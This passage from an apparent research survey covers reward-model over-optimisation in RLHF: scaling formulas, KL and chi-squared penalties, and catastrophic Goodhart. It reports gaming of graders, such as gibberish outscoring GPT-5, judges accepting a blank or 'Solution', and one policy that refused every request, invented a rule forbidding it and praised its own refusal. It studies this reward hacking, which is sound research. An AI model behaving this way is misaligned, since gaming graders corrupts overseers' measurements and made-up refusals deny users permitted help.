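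All three models had serious errors, but the right-hand column shows that training well past the best point mostly didn't find them. In a companion experiment with a simulated gold reward, the over-optimised policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. So even when a high attack rate shows that exploits exist, an ordinary training run may not find them.

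In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested text much further from normal language. They trained an attacker whose output passed through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary, so the reward model received strings of code fragments and pieces of words from several languages. The more effective of two versions of the attack averaged a score of 43.8 from the model ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. Across two reward models and both versions of the attack, between 93% and 100% of the gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

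The reward models gave low scores to nearly all gibberish, and the search found the rare exceptions. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, and the attacker's own output averaged −18 before training. The exceptions could also be very specific. Cutting one set of responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from over 30 to about 7.

A normal RLHF run is unlikely to produce such strings. Zhang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which would have discouraged them because a fluent reference model gives them almost no probability. But the experiment shows that a reward model's errors can be enormous, and the reassuring formula for noise does not hold when they are.

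Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses, even when they are given the right answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the reference answer and a response with no content, such as the single word "Solution" or a blank space, and asked only whether the response was correct. On average across ten such responses and five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. On one set of maths problems, Claude 4 accepted a blank space 58% of the time. These judges are now old, but they were widely trusted as graders at the time.

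A judge that reasons before it gives a score is harder to exploit, but policies can still learn to exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold reward. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning over-optimised in the usual way. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a reasoning judge, kept improving by the gold measure too. But the researchers checked more than 100 of its outputs, and in every one it refused the request, invented a rule forbidding it, and then praised its own refusal.

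Rewriting the large judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers' chosen gold reward showed no over-optimisation because it had the same error.

The judges' accuracy did not predict any of this. On ordinary responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against the larger judge still failed in a way that the gold judge could easily detect.

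### Do larger reward models have fewer exploits?

Using a larger reward model usually helps when everything else stays the same. Gao and colleagues compared reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the same data, and policies over-optimised less against the larger ones. Liu and colleagues tested non-reasoning judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against the larger judges peaked higher and failed later, but every policy had failed badly by the end of training.

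*WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models' ability to spot deceptive features improved steadily with both size and data. Measures of subjective preference showed no such trend, so scale may help less with qualities like tone, where developers most need a learned reward.

Comparisons between different reward models are much less consistent. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one. On average they preferred the good response between 68% and 84% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. In one category, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the good response only 21% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues' success rates fall a little as the targets get larger, but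 those targets also differed in their data and training. With so few pairs, the gap between 83% and 79% could easily be chance.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger judges are harder to fool. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to manipulate small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o was resistant. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found no steady trend with size. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses but was nearly useless as a judge. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and made few false acceptances, but false acceptances rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

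Newer training seems to help with known faults. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that four recent reward models were much less sycophantic than an older one, although all five still had a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with the user. A larger reward model trained on more data probably has fewer of the errors that an ordinary training run would encounter. But a determined search for errors still succeeded about four times in five against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and there is no sign of a size at which such searches stop working.

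### Stumbling on an exploit and looking for one

A policy can "find" exploits without understanding the reward model. The clearest case is best-of-n sampling, where the language model can't have learned anything about the reward model, and a bad response gets through because it happened to score highest of the n.

Reinforcement learning can also work by blind trial and error. The policy produces varied responses, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues found their empty phrases by accident when an ordinary training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and it was writing things like "Solution" because the judge kept accepting them.

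*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) records a similar decline in a policy trained on maths problems. By step 167 the policy was writing gibberish, which the judge approved after hallucinating an answer in it. From step 169 the policy wrote nothing, and the judge approved that too. This drift from one exploit to an even simpler one looks much more like trial and error than a plan.

A model could also exploit its reward knowingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes the grader rewards. Changing that belief should therefore change what a reward-seeker does. But a model told that its grader likes a certain coding style may adopt the style because it assumes the user likes it too. To separate these motives, the researchers fine-tune models on synthetic documents to make them believe that the grader wants one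 thing and another authority, such as the user, wants something else. They cite work from 2025 in which models learned from synthetic documents what reward models prefer, then behaved accordingly.

The earlier result suggests that a language model can behave differently because of its beliefs about a reward model, though the models may have assumed that users liked the outputs that the reward model scores highly. The researchers planted those beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF would produce them.

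It is harder to tell whether the refusing policy in Liu and colleagues' study was acting on a belief about a judge. It inserted a false marker for the end of its response and then assessed its own work, which reads like text written for a grader. But it was a small model that answered without reasoning first, and its gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers interpret this pattern as the model finding an effective strategy after enough exploration. Trial and error could produce such text without any belief about a judge, so the outputs alone can't show whether the model had one.

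The difference would show if the grader changed. If a new reward model ignored the word "Solution", a policy that had only learned the habit of writing it would get no benefit from doing so, and would have to find something else that scored well by trial and error. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader could adjust as soon as it learned that the grader had changed.

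## How does the damage grow with the strength of optimisation?

Developers who optimise against a flawed reward model need to know where quality peaks and how fast it falls afterwards. Work on this question still starts from the curves that Gao and colleagues plotted in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters.

Their policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The researchers labelled the response with the higher score from the gold reward model as preferred in each pair, so the labels contained no noise. They optimised policies against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

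### Two formulas

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference model. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes, moving the policy twice as far roughly quadruples it. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

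$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to each curve. Their values differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

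The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which gives

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The gold reward returns to its starting value when the bracket in the original formula reaches zero. For best-of-n, this happens at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it happens at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, which is $e$ times the peak distance and $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL divergence at the peak. A policy at that point scores the same on average as the reference model but writes quite different responses.

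For best-of-n, we can also convert KL divergence into a number of samples. Rank the reference model's possible responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. One random response has a rank $u$ that is uniform on that scale, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives $n \approx 147$.

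| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Responses drawn ($n$) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The curve is symmetrical in $d$ but extremely lopsided in $n$. Picking the best of 6 responses gives three-quarters of the maximum gain, and it takes 22,000 responses for over-optimisation to bring the gain back down to that level. Past the peak, the loss is $\beta$ times the square of the overshoot in $d$, so a modest overshoot loses little. With these numbers, drawing 1,400 responses, ten times the optimal number, would still keep 94% of the maximum gain.

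Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL divergence, because its divergence isn't tied to the logarithm of a sample count. In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarisation, it typically reached about 10 nats before quality began to fall, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. The divergence at which quality peaks is also very sensitive to the fitted coefficients. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the peak is at 7.4 nats, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves it to 20.

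Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula convincingly. They chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. That formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

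### Why gains follow the square root

The square root turns out to have a mathematical explanation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that it limits any method of optimisation, provided that very high rewards are no more common under the reference model than they would be in a normal distribution. The argument uses a standard inequality between two distributions. For any positive number $t$,

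$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big) \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r])}\right]$$

If the rewards have normal-like tails with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

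$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Doubling this maximum gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence, whatever the algorithm. Best-of-n comes close to the maximum. At 4 nats the maximum is 2.8 standard deviations, and the best of 147 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.6. The gain can grow faster only if the reward has fatter tails.

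The bound applies to both proxy and gold rewards, and Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$. If noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also rise linearly, but less steeply, so they used the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to measure regressional effects. They attributed $\beta$ mostly to extremal effects. On this reading, collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce the damage measured by $\beta$ but not the effect of noise.

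That interpretation is much more speculative than the formulas. A reader of Gao and colleagues' online post about the paper objected that there was no reason for the different effects to separate so neatly. Gao replied that at least some of the regressional part could be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models raised the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons each, and found that $\beta$ fell smoothly with size for both methods. For reinforcement learning, they could hold $\alpha$ constant across sizes and vary only $\beta$. The trends were regular enough to predict the best gold score attainable with a reward model of a given size.

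More recent experiments mostly agree that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports consistently higher gold scores with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, over several rounds of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. Each doubling of the training judge's size went with a gain of 116 to 136 gold Elo points (136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons). Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning kept improving up to 14 billion parameters, well above the policy's 4 billion. Among judges that reasoned first, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly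 better than the one with 14 billion.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding comparisons also raised the gold score once there were more than about 2,000, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not vary as regularly with the amount of data as they had with reward-model size.

The researchers suspected that only the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons mattered, however developers had achieved it, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues' results make the idea harder to believe. In one of their experiments, a reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps trained better policies than one saved after 300 steps, even though it agreed with the gold judge less often (79.2% of the time versus 82.3%).

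Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This held with both a small and a large reward model. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy did start with a higher gold score and had less to gain from optimisation. They warned that two sizes were too few to establish a trend.

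In Raychev and colleagues' study, larger policies generally peaked earlier when the judge reasoned before deciding. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130, although the 8-billion policy's peak was the highest. With a judge that did not reason, larger policies did better. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak in nats rather than training steps, because a larger policy might move the same number of nats in fewer steps. But in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy moved less per step, so that explanation may not work.

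### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

KL divergence gives smooth and repeatable curves within one method, but it is misleading for comparing methods. As OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each reinforcement learning step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

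The two methods look much more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy reward instead. For the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower gold reward than best-of-n, but it went on to reach a higher peak. Which method appears to over-optimise more therefore depends on how optimisation is measured.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose that a policy learns to begin each response with a harmless word that the reference model uses once in a thousand responses. This adds at least $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats of KL divergence, but the answers are as good as before. Now suppose that the reference model, asked about a certain drug, recommends a safe dose half the time and a dangerous one half the time. A policy that always recommends the dangerous dose has a KL divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on that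 prompt, and almost zero when averaged over all prompts. Gao and colleagues note more generally that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter behaviour while adding little KL divergence. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy is safe. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty also didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many researchers have treated as the exact KL divergence for best-of-n, is only an upper limit. In their simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. The best-of-n policy can do no more than always answer 1, so its KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n$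 is small enough that the same response is unlikely to come up twice. This is usually the case for long answers, but the formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Since 2023 many developers have skipped the reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known way of doing this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that for the reward gives

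$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ is once more the penalty weight. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The first term can then go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and fitting the comparisons trains the policy itself. The policy still has an implicit reward, but nobody runs a separate network to score its outputs.

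Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven penalty weights for each method. For all three methods, as the KL divergence grew, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones more often at first and then less often. With weak penalties, most models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

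Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the hump is better established than its exact equation.

Larger models over-optimised less here, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues had expected. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. The smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature to learn. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

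These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so the explanation must be that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose that one labeller prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that also does so. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that gives nearly all of it to C and splits the rest evenly. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods ended up giving substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

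### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in gold reward is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

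Either the data or the KL budget can be the limit, and while one of them is, adding more of the other doesn't help.

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool suitable as answers. Developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowing anything about rewards. No policy can then gain more than

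$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ follows from the same argument as Mroueh's bound. The part with $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The most that a policy can do is find the best of the suitable responses that somebody compared. If $Z$ is how far the best of these lies above average (or zero, if none does), then for any positive $t$ the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

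$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the researchers construct one. They take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which uses no more than $M$ comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws up to $e^K$ of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. Picking one of $s$ responses instead of a random one costs at most $\log s$ nats, so the policy stays within its budget. Its gain is the expected maximum of $s$ normal draws, which is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log s}$ when $s$ is large. The result is a gain of about

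$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{M})\}}$$

Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when there are many comparisons. If the labels are noisy, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons each won, and the gain is still of the same order.

The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 nats to the budget. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, the number of responses worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule is better for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset and the theory gives the right budget only up to a constant factor.

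Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They trained some proxies on exact labels and others on noisy labels, about a third of which were flipped. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the $n$ at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. They also tried an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same responses by the exponential of their proxy scores.

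For each of ten settings, they fitted four candidate formulas to the best gold reward from ten reward models. The table gives the share of variance each formula explained in four of those settings.

| Setting | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B proxy, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
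| 1.7B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B proxy, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula fitted best in eight of the ten settings, and significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels. For the smallest proxy the difference was never significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ was slightly ahead. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over so short a range a square root is nearly a straight line. Under either formula, returns to more data diminish quickly. Across that range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

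The budget rule has less direct support than the formula, because the fits concern how high the gold reward gets rather than the KL divergence at which it gets there. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, and were skewed towards low values in all four prompts that the researchers examined. The formula fitted anyway, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet tested it with human labels or by training a policy.

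The theory also explains why the gold reward would stop rising, but not why it would fall. The proxy in the construction is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any response the comparisons give no information about gets an average score. A policy with too large a budget would gain nothing from the excess, and its gold reward would level off. Real reward models can overrate unfamiliar responses, so the gold reward can fall.

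### What a simulated gold reward leaves out

The rise and fall also occurs without simulated judges. Human labellers' ratings showed it in the 2020 summarisation experiment, and *From Curiosity to Caution* reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where the gold measure is whether the answer is correct.

But an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce that shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n against it can do no harm. The same paper credits Khalaf and colleagues with identifying four possible patterns: steady improvement, the familiar rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Their paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), cites a proof that best-of-n suffers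 from reward hacking when $n$ is large, but the constant-error example shows that the proof can't apply to every proxy.

Simulated experiments also leave out part of the problem by design. Gao and colleagues distinguish three ways a reward model can fall short: it is less reliable on responses unlike its training data, it doesn't capture even that data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people really want. Their experiment covers only the first two, and they suggest that the third may account for most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do.

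The gold score can disagree with human judgement, as one of Gao and colleagues' examples shows. They asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and printed the response that the proxy chose from $n$ samples as $n$ grew. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. It had the highest gold score of all, 0.55, but most people would say that "A sponge" was the right answer.

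The gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 and named correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real labellers. Errors the models share don't lower the gold reward, so a simulation could make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Raychev and colleagues had a similar worry because all their models came from the Qwen3 family. By their gold measure, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. But when a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the policies trained by non-reasoning judges only 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting where non-reasoning judges appeared to win clearly, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line.

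## How far can over-optimisation be prevented or caught?

The KL penalty is the usual first defence, because most RLHF training already includes one. Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty weights. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, the policy had about the same gold reward whether the penalty was heavy, light or absent. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner, so it had the same effect as stopping training early.

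In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noted that PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference model. This indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

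Stopping early is still worth doing because it can prevent the worst outputs, but it gives up some possible improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained small open models against a single reward model fitted to noisy labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation, but the final policy was significantly worse than policies they obtained by other methods.

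### A tiny divergence and an enormous score

A policy can also stay very close to the reference model and still earn an enormous proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. This means that under the reference model, the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Formally, for every $a > 0$,

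$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(r > x) = \infty$$

Scores that follow a power law, such as $P(r > x) = 1/x^2$, are heavy-tailed. Normally distributed scores are light-tailed.

The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$ smaller than $t$. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the other responses to make room. Each favoured response scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

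$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at $c$, which can be as large as we like.

Suppose that $c = 10$, and compare a heavy tail of $1/t^2$ with a light tail of $e^{-t}$:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
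|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average proxy reward rises by about 20 in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 10 nats in the light-tailed rows, however rare the favoured responses are, and almost zero in the heavy-tailed rows.

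If the favoured responses get their huge scores from errors in the reward model, the policy can write a few bad responses and otherwise behave like the reference model, so its average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". With a heavy tail, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also no longer applies, because the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite for every penalty weight and the objective has no maximum.

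The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A model with a limit on response length can also produce only finitely many responses, so their scores can't be unbounded. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

When error and quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, the same paper proves a more encouraging result: as the penalty weakens, quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model is exactly right except on responses within one standard deviation of the mean, where its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But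 nearly all the highest scores go to responses from that middle range with large positive errors, so as selection becomes stricter, average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (The example comes from Kwa and colleagues, who give the limit as zero. Working it through gives one, but quality still stops rising, as they argue.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

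Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

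Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the Llama model but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 scored much higher, but it is so improbable that using it would probably add just as little reward per nat.

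Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore probably not what happens in ordinary RLHF, although the evidence comes from only two fairly small reward models. Developers can also rule it out by capping the reward, but this is a drawback when large differences in reward are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Kwa and colleagues conclude more broadly that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

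### Pessimism about rare responses

The KL penalty is weak here because it charges only for the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

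In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence is about 50 in every row of the table, so the policy can't escape the charge by favouring ever rarer responses. (With an even heavier tail it still could.)

The proposal is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means assuming the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain. To see why it works, let $\Delta$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $\Delta^2$ over the reference model's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

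$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right] \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

A limit on the chi-squared divergence, unlike one on the KL divergence, guarantees a limit on how much reward-model error the policy can exploit on average.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by $(r-\lambda)/\beta$, or by zero where that is negative, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A high score therefore raises a response's probability linearly instead of exponentially. The earlier example had a good response (quality 0.9, score 1), a mediocre one and a rare exploit (quality 0.1, score 1.5). At a penalty weight of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 0.81, so the good response's probability is $0.495 \times 0.19/0.1$, or about 93%, and the exploit's is the remaining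 7%. Under a KL penalty with the same weight, the exploit's probability was 75%.

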